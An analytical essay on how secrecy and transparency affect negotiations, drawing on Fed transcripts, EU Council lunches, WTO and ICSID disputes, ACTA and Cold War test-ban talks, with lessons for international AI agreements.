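Even if the other side believes a leader's promise, the leader may be unable to keep it. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which negotiators face foreign counterparts at one table and their own legislators, ministries and interest groups at another. Putnam calls the set of deals that these domestic groups would approve a country's win-set. The two sides can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

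Suppose two countries are dividing a gain of 100, and each legislature insists on at least 30. Any split between 30–70 and 70–30 will pass. If one legislature raises its minimum to 50, its negotiator can honestly refuse anything less, and the least the country can get from a deal rises from 30 to 50. If the legislature insists on 75, no split will satisfy both countries and the talks fail.

American negotiators used a skeptical Senate as leverage when they bargained over the Panama Canal. The secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would need the support of at least 67 senators. The tactic works in private talks as long as the other side can see that the senators are skeptical and will get a vote. An executive that plans to keep the deal from the legislature gives up this leverage.

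Secrecy also risks what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a negotiator sincerely makes a promise and then can't get it approved. In his classic example, which did not involve a secret deal, American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks promised to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Secrecy makes such failures more likely, because negotiators can't find out what legislators would accept without telling them something. Negotiators may also not learn whether a deal would be accepted until after they have made it. Putnam notes that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages in the 1980s, and that the talks collapsed as soon as they became public.

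Publicity can also shrink the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, by bringing in people who would lose little if the talks failed and are therefore harder to satisfy. Putnam gives this as one reason that professional diplomats value secrecy. Wilson expected publicity to help in 1919, when he toured the United States to rally support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected the treaty.

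Congress reached a compromise after the Kennedy Round, passing a law in 1974 that introduced the no-amendment votes and advisory committees of US trade policy. Foreign governments could then be more confident that an American concession would survive.

### Favors with a hidden price

Leaders sometimes want things from a negotiation that have little to do with their country's interests. In 2016 President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan wanted a one-to-one meeting with President Obama, and American officials hinted that he might get one if he met certain demands, including the release of political prisoners. He released two prisoners but got a meeting with the vice president instead. A month later he imprisoned two other activists.

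In *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2021), Matt Malis and Alastair Smith model a trade in which a domestic leader offers a foreign leader a concession in return for a visit. The visit is valuable because a rival at home takes it as a sign that a well-informed foreign leader expects the domestic one to stay in power. But a larger concession makes the visit a weaker sign, because the foreign leader may have come only for the concession.

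In the model, no deal ever happens if the rival can watch the bargaining. A leader's risk of losing office is the square of the rival's estimate that a challenge would succeed, because a higher estimate makes the rival both more likely to try and more likely to win. An estimate of 50% means a risk of 25%. A deal might lower the estimate to 30% if the visit took place and raise it to 70% if it didn't, with equal chances. The risk would then be either 9% or 49%, which averages 29%. The leader is safer offering nothing, because the rival can see that there was no offer and doesn't read anything into the missing visit, so the risk stays at 25%.

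When talks are secret, the rival can't tell whether a visit failed to happen because the domestic leader is weak or because nobody discussed one. Secrecy makes deals possible, and these always benefit the foreign leader. They benefit the domestic leader only if rivals had little reason to expect a visit. If rivals did expect one, its absence makes the leader look weak, so the leader may concede a lot to get it and end up worse off than with no foreign contact at all. Malis and Smith suggest that such a leader might want more open talks, to show that they did not concede even more.

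The model leaves out voters, but they may well be the ones who lose out. An agreement negotiated in private could contain a weak or burdensome term whose real purpose was to secure a summit, and nobody could tell from the text.

### What a lasting obligation needs

Some concessions, such as dropping a demand, are complete as soon as a government makes them. The other side can see that the demand is gone, and the public never needs to know who gave way. Private talks suit these concessions, which have helped start many larger deals, including through the SALT and Iran back channels.

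An obligation that lasts for years is harder to keep in secret. The temptation to cheat keeps coming back, and elections can bring in a new leader who may not feel bound by the promise. Officials who don't know about it can't carry it out. Secrecy also restricts what the parties can promise. The essay *Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders* points out that secret alliances have to be shallower than public ones, because steps that would deepen them, such as stationing troops on an ally's territory, would reveal them. By the same reasoning, inspections that people might notice will be hard to include in a secret agreement.

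The Bonn economic summit of 1978 shows how private maneuvering and public obligations can work together. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to spend more to stimulate the economy, and President Carter agreed to end controls on domestic oil prices. Putnam found that Schmidt privately favored the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant, and that American officials had quietly asked foreign governments to put more pressure on the United States. The resulting pledges, however, were specific and public. Germany and Japan carried out theirs more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, so he could have taken the benefits and broken his promise. He kept it, and Putnam thinks an important reason was the diplomatic and political damage that breaking it would have done.

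How much must be made public depends on who would punish a breach. If the other government would, confidential inspection reports may be enough. If voters or a legislature are supposed to, they need to know what their leaders promised and whether those leaders are doing it. In their talks on AI, the United States and China could settle in private which of them gives way on the size of computing cluster that triggers an inspection. But the agreed size would have to be in a text that officials and companies can read, and the inspectors would need some way to find the clusters.

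## What changed when closed meetings were opened to view?

If secrecy helps negotiators compromise, closed talks should succeed more often than open ones. But if negotiators mainly choose closed talks for hard disputes, comparing success rates can hide the benefit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that secrecy raises the chance of agreement by 10 percentage points, from 80% to 90% in easy disputes and from 30% to 40% in hard ones. Out of 100 disputes of each kind, negotiators meet in secret for 80 of the hard ones and 20 of the easy ones. Half of the secret talks then succeed, compared with 70% of the open ones, so secrecy looks harmful even though it improved the chance of agreement in both kinds of dispute. Secrecy can also look more helpful than it is, if governments open a secret channel only when they suspect that the other side is ready to settle.

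Elster's comparison of the American convention with the French Assembly has a similar weakness, since the two differed in much more than whether they met in public. The Americans, for instance, knew that state conventions would examine their text before it took effect. With only two assemblies to compare, nobody can say how much of the contrast was due to secrecy.

Bodies that changed their rules provide better evidence, because many of the same people did the same job before and after. The evidence is better still when they didn't choose the change, as happened at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

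### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

The Fed's Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington, one of whom chairs it, and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over the tapes, but only after typing out nearly every word and filing a copy.

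In October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts of its meetings existed. Most members had not known this. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members then assumed that the public would eventually read whatever they said. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

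Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, argue that the change makes a good natural experiment because it surprised the members and wasn't a response to how they had been debating. The change was mild, though, because the meetings themselves stayed closed. The experiment tests the effect of expecting to be read later, and a live audience might have a larger effect.

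The transcripts also show how much disagreement the published votes had left out. For *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded who objected to Greenspan's proposals. By her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement with his interest rate proposal 11.8% of the time, but the official dissent rate was only 7.5%. Members without a vote voiced disagreement 19.3% of the time.

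*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses these data to compare the periods before and after the change, and finds that members became more reluctant to dissent. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives counts for voting members, leaving out 1993 itself. Each period has 32 meetings and about 320 recorded opinions.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
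|---|---|---|
| Governors voicing disagreement | 17 | 5 |
| Regional presidents voicing disagreement | 31 | 22 |
| Governors voting against | 16 | 2 |
| Regional presidents voting against | 19 | 11 |

Voiced disagreement fell by 44% overall. Swank and colleagues checked whether it fell because the later years were calmer, and concluded that interest rate policy had, if anything, become more complicated.

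Publishing the transcripts may not fully explain the fall in dissent. The Fed had published members' votes all along, yet dissenting votes fell by 63%, more than dissent in the discussion did. Something else, such as the arrival of new governors, may have made the committee more agreeable. Hansen and colleagues followed the 19 people who were members at the time of the change and found no average increase in language that signals agreement. Their measure infers dissent only indirectly, from the subjects a member talks about, but the result is a reason for caution about the raw counts.

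### More preparation and less argument

Hansen and colleagues also looked for a benefit. A member who expects people to read the transcript has a reason to prepare, to look competent. For the same reason, the member may agree with everyone else to avoid being the only person to make a mistake. The researchers call the first the discipline effect and the second the conformity effect.

They could look for the two effects separately because each meeting had two main discussions. In the first, members described the state of the economy, usually after weeks of gathering information. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare.

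After 1993 the policy discussion became more like a series of speeches. The average member used 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also used 45% more numbers in the policy discussion and 53% more in the economic discussion.

The changes in these averages could have other causes. The economy changed, and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interruptions. The researchers therefore compared newcomers with veterans. Both groups faced the same economy and the same editors, but veterans already had established reputations. If the transcripts mattered because members cared about their reputations, newcomers should have changed more.

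Newcomers at the Fed changed in both the ways the theory predicts. In the economic discussion, their use of numbers rose more than that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, and the difference was about 48% of the earlier average. They also brought up a wider range of subjects. But they took less part in the policy discussion. The number of questions they asked fell more than veterans' did, by a difference of 52% of the earlier average, and they covered fewer subjects. They also became more likely to use the language of agreement, though only by 3.5%.

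To weigh the benefit of better preparation against the harm of conformity, the researchers measured influence with a method similar to Google's for ranking web pages. A member scored highly if colleagues took up the subjects that member talked about. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially over what Greenspan discussed. The researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. That is reasonable, although a colleague can take up a subject without learning anything useful from it.

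The conformity is surprising because theories of posturing predict that an audience makes people more stubborn. The difference probably depends on what the audience admires. Committee members wanted to look like good economists, and an economist who disagrees with all the others risks being wrong alone. But a negotiator who wants to look loyal gains by disagreeing with the other side. Even experts can disagree more in front of an audience, since some models predict that people who know how able they are will exaggerate their differences to look confident. The Fed results therefore show that an audience changes what people say, but not that it would make treaty negotiators more likely to agree.

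### Moving the argument elsewhere

Opening a formal meeting can also cause displacement, in which members who dislike being overheard move the real bargaining to a corridor, an office or a restaurant. Greenspan predicted that publication would encourage one-to-one discussions beforehand, with the meetings "merely announcing already agreed-upon positions".

Swank and colleagues explain displacement with a model of three experts deciding whether to change a policy. Competent experts read the evidence correctly, so they agree with each other, while incompetent ones guess. Suppose half of all experts are competent, and a change is worth making only if all three favor it. Outsiders who see a change can infer that the members agreed, so they should raise their estimate that any one member is competent from 50% to 64%. If the policy stays the same, the members may have disagreed, and the estimate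 falls to 46%.

A closed committee therefore has a reason to make changes even when one member has doubts, because change makes every member look clever. Letting the public watch removes this incentive, since any disagreement is then visible. But the members still want to hide disagreement, so they meet beforehand. If all of them attend this pre-meeting, the public is no better off than with a closed committee. If some are left out, the others may decide with less information. Swank and colleagues conclude that open meetings preceded by private ones are typically worse for the public than simply keeping meetings closed, though they can be better when members care a great deal about their reputations.

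Events at the Fed fit the model fairly well. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that Greenspan at first visited the governors one by one before each meeting. Later he met them as a group the day before, in what Meyer called "a much truer give-and-take" than the official meeting. The regional presidents did not attend, which could explain why disagreement in the official meetings fell by 71% among governors but only 29% among presidents. The difference lasted, with presidents casting 72 of the 76 dissenting votes from 1994 to 2013 (Calomiris 2020).

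But Meyer joined after the change, so his account can't show that the private visits were new. A shift to private discussion doesn't explain everything, either. Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at the regional presidents, who had the least opportunity to talk privately with the governors.

### Lunch at the Council of the European Union

The Council of the European Union is closer to an international negotiation than the Fed is, because its members are ministers who answer to voters at home, and it also opened much further. According to Kleine's early draft of *Negotiating with your mouth full*, its meetings were almost entirely secret until the late 1990s. When the Guardian newspaper took it to court over its secrecy, the Council argued that ministers had to be able to change position, "perhaps to the extent of abandoning their national instructions". The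 Council lost the case, and rules adopted later, in 2001, made public access to documents the norm. Since the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, anyone has been able to watch live as ministers debate laws.

Kleine cites James Cross, who found that the Council published many more documents in this period, but mainly on less sensitive matters. Comparing published files with unpublished ones would therefore bring back the selection effect.

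*Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) found that ministers took more informal breaks, such as working lunches, as the Council became more open. They also took more when they had reason to fear a backlash at home, especially from opponents of the EU. The paper draws on records of Council meetings from 1990 to 2019, a period in which these breaks became much more common. Ministers often used them to discuss controversial topics. At a working lunch, each government normally has one person at the table, and nobody takes minutes.

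Kleine's draft, which covers the years to 2018, counts 790 meal breaks in 2,270 meetings. Their share rose sharply around 1995, 2000 and 2005. New countries joined the EU in 1995 and 2004, so ministers may have wanted to talk in a smaller group simply because the room was crowded. One official compared the room to a Brussels railway station at rush hour. The count also includes only the meals that official documents mention. When the whole meeting was secret, officials may have seen less need to record that a discussion took place over lunch, although those Kleine interviewed said their practice had not changed.

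The individual cases are more persuasive than the counts. In 2013, agriculture ministers were debating a reform of EU farm subsidies in public when the chair called a lunch break. Afterwards the chair announced a compromise without saying which governments had won concessions or given up demands. Alexander Stubb, then a member of the European Parliament, had complained years earlier that "many of the main decisions are now taken over lunches".

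The farm lunch gave ministers the protection that Stasavage's model attributes to closed doors, since voters could see the result but not who had yielded. *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) concludes that these conversations make agreement easier. Much of the support comes from officials, who may like working in private for other reasons. The Covid pandemic offered a rough test, because ministers stopped meeting in person and could no longer have lunch together. Talks risked becoming harder, and ministers passed more of the work to their ambassadors, who were still meeting face to face.

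Publicity can sometimes help the Council agree, too. According to LSE's *The trade-off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision-making*, the government chairing the meetings can use public scrutiny to press others to drop selfish arguments.

### Did the decisions themselves change?

Most of this evidence is about behavior, such as using more numbers, asking fewer questions and having longer lunches. A committee can change how it discusses an issue and still reach the same decision. To show an effect on content, researchers would need to compare what the committee decided with what it would have decided under the other rule.

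*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses the Fed's unexpected decision in 1993 to publish its meeting transcripts to estimate how much committee members care about their reputations. It then compares the real committee with a modeled one whose members don't care at all. The real committee serves an unbiased public better, because wanting to look competent and fair does more good than conformity does harm, even allowing for members who defy expectations to look independent. However, this result measures the effect of caring about reputation rather than the effect of openness, since members had reputations to protect before the transcripts were published.

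Laboratory experiments avoid the selection effect, because the experimenter decides who may talk in private. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman (2016) had people bargain with and without competition for the favor of those in power. With competition, people used private messages to make backroom deals. When the researchers required all messages to be public, competition fell and the outcomes became more equal.

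To see how this could happen, suppose five people are dividing $100, and the person who proposes a division needs only two other votes. In private, each of the other four can offer to accept a little less than the rest, so the proposer keeps most of the money. When everyone can see the offers, the four may be ashamed to undercut one another.

This result bears directly on content because it concerns who gets what. It probably applies better to a government's negotiations with AI companies than to treaty talks. A government that deals separately with several companies might get them to compete in private, each offering something in return for lighter treatment. Treaty negotiators have less power to play weaker parties against each other, because a state can refuse to join. A more equal split also doesn't show that an agreement is strict. Companies could share the costs of a safety rule equally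 because the rule required almost nothing of them.

Openness can also affect the agenda. In 2002 the World Trade Organization (WTO) cut the usual wait before it published internal documents from eight or nine months to between six and twelve weeks. Park and Kim (2023), in *International Bureaucrats under the Spotlight*, studied the documents of the WTO's council on intellectual property, which covers disputes such as access to patented medicines. After the change, the WTO's permanent staff became more likely to report on the subjects that most divided member governments. Park and Kim think the staff wanted to show the public that their work mattered. An official report might make a problem harder for governments to ignore, but the study doesn't show that governments agreed on better rules.

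### How far committees resemble treaty talks

The Fed is a poor model of a treaty negotiation in one important respect, because it can't fail to reach a decision. If members disagree, the interest rate stays where it is, and they meet again in a few weeks. The main danger of posturing in a treaty negotiation is that the talks collapse, so the Fed evidence can't show how large that danger is.

The Fed chair is also unusually powerful. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the chair's preferred change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. No government has that power over another in treaty talks, so a government that stops objecting to a treaty may change the outcome much more than a newcomer who stops challenging the chair.

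EU ministers are a better match for AI negotiators, since they represent different countries and bargain over binding rules. But they hold nearly 80 meetings a year, so a minister who gives way on fishing can hope for help on farm subsidies. They also work within institutions that will still exist if they fail to agree. Two rival governments negotiating over AI for the first time have neither advantage, and may also find it harder to continue talks informally over lunch.

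The Fed is a better guide to the technical side of AI talks, where specialists might compare methods of testing a model before anyone decides on the rules. Like the committee's members, they would be experts with reputations to protect. If they knew outsiders would read the transcript in five years, they might bring better data, but they might also ask fewer questions about each other's results, which would be a serious loss if one of the tests didn't work.

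## What has secrecy done to trade and investment deals?

Trade talks can collapse, so they test the case for privacy better than meetings of a committee that has to set an interest rate. They also leave evidence, because customs officials count the goods crossing a border even when the terms of a deal are secret.

### How a trade round works

In a trade round, many governments bargain over many products at once. One might cut its tariffs on cars if another buys more of its beef, while the second wants something from a third. Governments usually treat the result as a single package, so no concession is final until they have settled the rest.

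The WTO has more than 160 members and normally decides by consensus. To make progress, its director-general invites at most a few dozen delegations to private meetings, called Green Room meetings after his or her conference room. These delegations look for a compromise and take it to the other members, who can still refuse it. At the 1999 Seattle conference, many African, Caribbean and Latin American ministers objected to being left out and threatened to withhold their consent. The conference collapsed, although the United States and the EU were also far from agreement.

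The Cato commentary's worry that opponents will attack a deal point by point is most serious for a package like this, because an early leak arms the losers before the winners know they have won. Sugar growers who hear that their tariff is going will start lobbying at once, but the carmakers who would benefit may not yet have been promised anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a package takes protection away from five industries, and that each has a 20% chance of blocking its own concession if it is warned early. If losing any one concession unravels the exchange, the package survives only

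0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

of the time. If the government waits until the package is complete, the carmakers can lobby too, and legislators can compare the gains with the losses.

The American system of cleared advisers fits this argument badly. Most of the advisers come from companies and trade associations, and they can comment on drafts while the talks continue. When the talks end, their committees report on whether the deal serves American interests. Officials need this advice because a valve manufacturer knows better than a diplomat what a rule on valves would do. But if the purpose of secrecy is to stop industries from blocking concessions, showing them the drafts is odd. The advisers can't rouse the public because they can't publish what they read, but unlike consumers and small firms without a seat, they can still press officials in private.

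### Private settlements at the WTO

The WTO also settles disputes, and researchers have measured who gains from privacy in them. A government that thinks another has broken the trade rules must first hold private consultations with it. If the consultations fail, a panel can hear the case and publish a ruling, often hundreds of pages long. If the governments settle early, they may reveal almost nothing. Hungary and Croatia, for example, told the WTO in one sentence that they had found a solution.

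Under WTO rules, a government that lifts a barrier for one member must lift it for all. But in a trade dispute, the accused government would rather let in one competitor than all of them, and the complaining government would rather not share what it has won. When the United States pressed Japan over beef, Japan created a category of beef that only the United States exported and opened its market to it.

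Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, looked for such favoritism in 242 disputes brought between 1995 and 2011. They couldn't read the settlements, so they tracked the accused country's imports of the disputed products for five years after each dispute ended. Within each dispute, they compared the complaining country's exports with those of other members, allowing for earlier trade and the size of each economy.

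| How the dispute ended | Complaining country's advantage over other members |
|---|---|
| Early private settlement | About 55% ($750,000 a year compared with $484,000) |
| Public ruling | About 4%, which could easily be chance |

The losers were therefore mostly countries that took no part in the talks. Complainants did not also do better after public rulings, so their gains probably don't just reflect that countries complain when they have the most to gain. Some disputes concern only two countries, especially those over anti-dumping duties, which target particular exporters. Those could explain the result if they usually settled early, but 24 went to a ruling and only 6 settled. The result also held when Kucik and Pelc left out complaints by the United States and the EU, so it was not just a matter of powerful countries getting their way.

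The evidence is still weaker than it looks in the table. Only the advantage after settlements is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that it differs from the advantage after rulings. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The study also can't show that outsiders would have been better off with no settlement. Other members exported more on average after rulings ($2.95 million a year) than after settlements ($1.67 million), but that may be because governments fight longer over bigger markets.

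Some consultations are less private than others, because governments with an interest in a dispute can ask to sit in. Their presence makes a settlement less likely but can improve its terms for countries outside the room. Earlier research that Kucik and Pelc cite found that observers cut the odds of a settlement by more than half, and that having five made one almost impossible. But when the parties did settle, one observer raised the typical exports of countries outside the room from $1.9 million to over $3.5 million. The export finding is less certain, since governments may prefer to sit in on disputes where there is more trade to win.

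Kucik and Pelc blame hidden outcomes more than private talks. They suggest keeping the consultations private but having the WTO's director-general review each settlement before approving it. Similarly, when the US Justice Department settles with a company accused of breaking antitrust law, a judge must confirm that the deal is in the public interest.

Japan's beef category had a neutral-looking definition that only one exporter could meet. Negotiators could easily do the same in an AI agreement. For example, a government could agree in private on a safety test that one company's models already pass, and rivals who saw only the final wording might not realize why they kept failing.

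### Hidden awards in investment disputes

Companies can also bring cases against governments. If a government seizes a foreign company's mine or changes the rules so much that the mine becomes worthless, the company can often take the government to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. The public learns that the case exists, but either side can insist on keeping the result secret. A side normally has to decide this near the start of the case.

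*Predictability Versus Flexibility* (Hafner-Burton, Steinert-Threlkeld and Victor, 2016) examines the 246 cases that ICSID concluded between 1972 and early 2012. About two-fifths had secret outcomes, and most of those were settlements. Secrecy was more common in disputes over mines, roads and other long-lived projects, where the company and the government would have to keep working together. It was also more common when the government had already lost publicly. The researchers estimate that an average government with no public losses had less than a 14% chance of a secret outcome, compared with more than 60% for one with two.

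These findings fit both a favorable and an unfavorable view of secrecy. Secrecy may let a government and a power company compromise over electricity prices without either backing down in front of voters or shareholders. It may also hide a government's bad record from the next investor. The study shows when the parties choose secrecy, but not whether secrecy changes the terms. A simple comparison of secret and public outcomes wouldn't show that either, because the parties choose secrecy more often in some kinds of cases than in others.

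Siemens won an award against Argentina but gave it up after public scrutiny revealed that the company had obtained its contracts through corruption. Chevron's dispute with Bangladesh was supposed to stay secret. The state gas company was Chevron's only customer there and charged it a 4% fee for moving gas. Bangladesh won in 2010, and the local press reported it immediately. Chevron still announced an expansion of its gas project there in 2012, so exposure did not ruin the relationship that secrecy was supposed to protect. The relationship might have suffered more if Bangladesh had lost and the result had leaked.

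ICSID has tried to become more open, most notably by changing its rules in 2006. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Social Cost of Secrecy in International Investment Arbitration* (2015) reports that secret arbitration became noticeably more likely afterward. The reforms may not have caused the increase, but they left both sides free to choose secrecy. A few investment treaties require publication, and all seven cases in the data that came under such a requirement were public.

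### A treaty that leaked while negotiators were writing it

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) offers a rare chance to compare drafts. The United States, Japan, the EU and several other governments began formal talks in 2008 on stricter enforcement of copyright, trademarks and other intellectual property rights. They did not invite Brazil, India or China, which favored looser rules.

The governments negotiating the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) promised that it would not change domestic law, but for two years the public saw no draft. A 56-page draft leaked in March 2010, which allowed Ermert (2010), in *Leaked ACTA Text Shows Possible Contradictions With National Laws*, to check the promise against the wording. The European Parliament voted 633 to 13 to demand the text, according to Techdirt's *ACTA Released, Only Very Slightly Less Awful Than Expected* (2010), and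 threatened to take the European Commission to court. The governments published a draft in April.

Publishing the draft also corrected a rumor about ACTA. Pinsent Masons' *Secret copyright treaty published* reported that the draft did not require countries to disconnect people from the internet after three copyright offenses, something many critics had feared.

In *An Overview and the Evolution of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA)* (2011), Margot Kaminski, then at Yale Law School, compared the April draft with the final text of December 2010. The table gives some of the changes she identified.

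| Subject | April 2010 | December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers | American and European proposals for removing infringing material | Dropped |
| Criminal copyright offenses | Could include large-scale copying with no financial motive | Commercial activity only |
| Rights covered | Undecided in several chapters between all rights and only copyright and trademarks | Nearly all rights, with some exceptions for patents |
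| Small commercial shipments | Possible exemption from border checks | Included in border checks |
| Rights of defendants | A proposed clause protecting them | Dropped |
| Outside observers at the treaty's committee | A clause allowing them | Dropped, leaving the committee to decide |

The first two changes softened the clauses that had caused the most public anger, while most of the others made the treaty stricter. Far fewer people had campaigned about small shipments or the committee's observers. Exposure seems to have protected the public on the clauses it was watching, which may be a small part of a long text.

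The leaks may not have caused even the softening. Geist (2010), in *ACTA Text Leaks*, reported that the United States had dropped its demands on internet providers by August "in the face of opposition", but some of that opposition came from other governments. The EU was also resisting American proposals on digital locks, the software that prevents copying. European negotiators might have won these arguments in secret. The April draft is also an imperfect starting point for comparison, because the governments prepared it for publication after the first leak.

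Whether the changes improved the treaty depends on the standard used to judge them. Gigi Sohn, president of the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, called the revised text a "qualified victory", according to MediaPost's *Revised Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement Satisfies Digital-Rights Advocates*. But the internet chapter had become less strict, which a film studio could reasonably call a loss. Making a draft public gives influence to people who are organized and following the talks. With ACTA, those people largely wanted weaker rules. If the people paying closest attention to a draft AI agreement are developers who dislike testing, publishing it could weaken the terms.

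ACTA also shows that better terms, at least in the eyes of critics, do not guarantee passage. The Obama administration treated it as an executive agreement, which limited the role of Congress. In Europe it needed the consent of the European Parliament, which rejected it on July 4, 2012, by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. According to the European Parliament (2012), many of those who abstained had wanted to wait for a court ruling on whether the treaty was compatible with EU law. This was the first time the Parliament had used its new power to reject a trade agreement. ACTA never received the six ratifications it needed to take effect.

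David Martin, the member who led the Parliament's work on ACTA, said that it was too vague and could be misused against citizens' liberties. The vagueness may have come partly from the earlier pressure. The April draft had proposed cooperation between internet providers and copyright owners, but the final text referred to cooperation "within the business community", which Kaminski considered a euphemism. When a clause is exposed, negotiators can remove it or make it harder to understand.

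Secrecy gave ACTA's opponents a good argument, but it was not their only one. Dür and Mateo (2014) found it puzzling that a few citizen groups with little money had defeated a treaty with strong business support. Timing helped these groups, because huge online protests had stopped two copyright bills in the US Congress in January 2012, just before the ACTA protests spread across Europe. ACTA might have been defeated even if it had been negotiated openly.

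### The Pacific and Atlantic deals

Kaminski predicted that the clauses cut from ACTA would return in the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that the United States was negotiating with countries around the Pacific. She was largely right. The text that the 12 governments finished in October 2015 included rules on how internet providers should deal with infringing material, and criminal penalties for some large-scale copying done without a profit motive. The governments had published no drafts before then.

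Secrecy can't fully explain the clauses' return, since they survived even after WikiLeaks published a draft of the intellectual property chapter in 2013. American bargaining power seems to have mattered more. After the United States withdrew in January 2017, the other 11 countries went ahead without it and suspended 22 provisions, including the rules on internet providers.

Closed talks did not always produce secretive terms. Hafner-Burton and colleagues count the TPP, which was negotiated in secret, among the agreements that moved investment arbitration toward greater openness.

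The TPP's negotiators reached agreement, so secrecy may have helped at that stage, but Congress never voted on the deal. By the 2016 election, both main presidential candidates opposed it, largely because of its expected effect on American jobs. The full text had been public for a year by then, and it is hard to say how many voters would have felt differently if they had seen the drafts.

The EU tried a more open approach in its talks with the United States on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), which began in 2013. It published its negotiating instructions in October 2014 and began publishing its detailed proposals in January 2015. Eliasson (2016) argued in *The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership* that politics and public acceptance, rather than economics, would decide whether the deal succeeded.

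Public pressure changed what the EU asked for. In 2014 it held a public consultation on letting foreign investors take governments to private arbitration, and received about 150,000 replies, most of them hostile. The following year it proposed a permanent investment court with a right of appeal, and it later included one in its agreement with Canada. But in TTIP the court remained only an EU proposal, because the talks stopped in late 2016 without an agreement.

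The success of the closed talks and the failure of the open ones are weak evidence that secrecy helps. European groups were campaigning against TTIP well before the EU published its proposals, and the EU opened up partly because people already distrusted the talks. *How interest groups influence public opinion* (Dür, 2018) found in a survey experiment that hearing that the talks were held behind closed doors made people slightly less favorable to the deal. The two sides also disagreed on substance, and Donald Trump's election in November 2016 made an early deal unlikely.

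TTIP was not a full test of open negotiation either. The United States kept its proposals confidential, and the two sides did not publish their combined drafts, although Greenpeace leaked many of them in May 2016. The EU published what it was asking for but not what it might give up in return, and the argument for privacy is mainly about protecting such concessions.

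## What has secrecy done to arms control agreements?

Outsiders seldom learn what trade negotiators would have given up in the end. They can sometimes learn this about arms control, because governments have released many of their Cold War letters, cables and meeting notes. Researchers can use these records to compare what leaders demanded in public with what they would have accepted in private.

### Three inspections or seven?

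In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests. Instruments could detect tests from a distance in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests were harder to identify because they resemble earthquakes on a seismograph, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The two sides argued for years about how many visits to allow (TIME chronology; Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

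| Date | Yearly inspections the West wanted | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | About 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None discussed | 0 |

The difference between three and seven inspections affected the chance of catching a hidden test. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), which records a White House meeting, gives an estimate of about 60 suspicious events a year. Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among 60 events and inspectors had picked sites at random. Three inspections would have had a 23% chance of finding at least one test, five would have had 36%, and seven 47%. Under the invented payoffs used earlier, a government keeps its word only if the chance of discovery is above 40%, so seven inspections would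 have deterred cheating and three would not. Real inspectors would have done better than chance by using seismic data, if their hosts had let them inspect the sites properly.

The quarrel began with a misunderstanding in private. Late in 1962 Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, talked informally with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean insisted that he had suggested eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy to accept what he took to be an offer, and Kennedy had to tell him that the United States hadn't made one. A Soviet official said that his leaders felt "hoodwinked", according to the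 Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*.

In January 1963 the White House released Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), which made it awkward to change the number of inspections under negotiation. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. But the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, thought offering five at Geneva was risky: "A rejection would be very bad politically for you" (quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on his letter). In April the two leaders wrote to Khrushchev that, under the existing methods of negotiating, a move by either side might look like conceding a point without getting a treaty in return. They proposed private talks instead (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy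 in the Soviet Union*, 1963). Two days after Khrushchev received their letter, a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, reported the approach in *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963).

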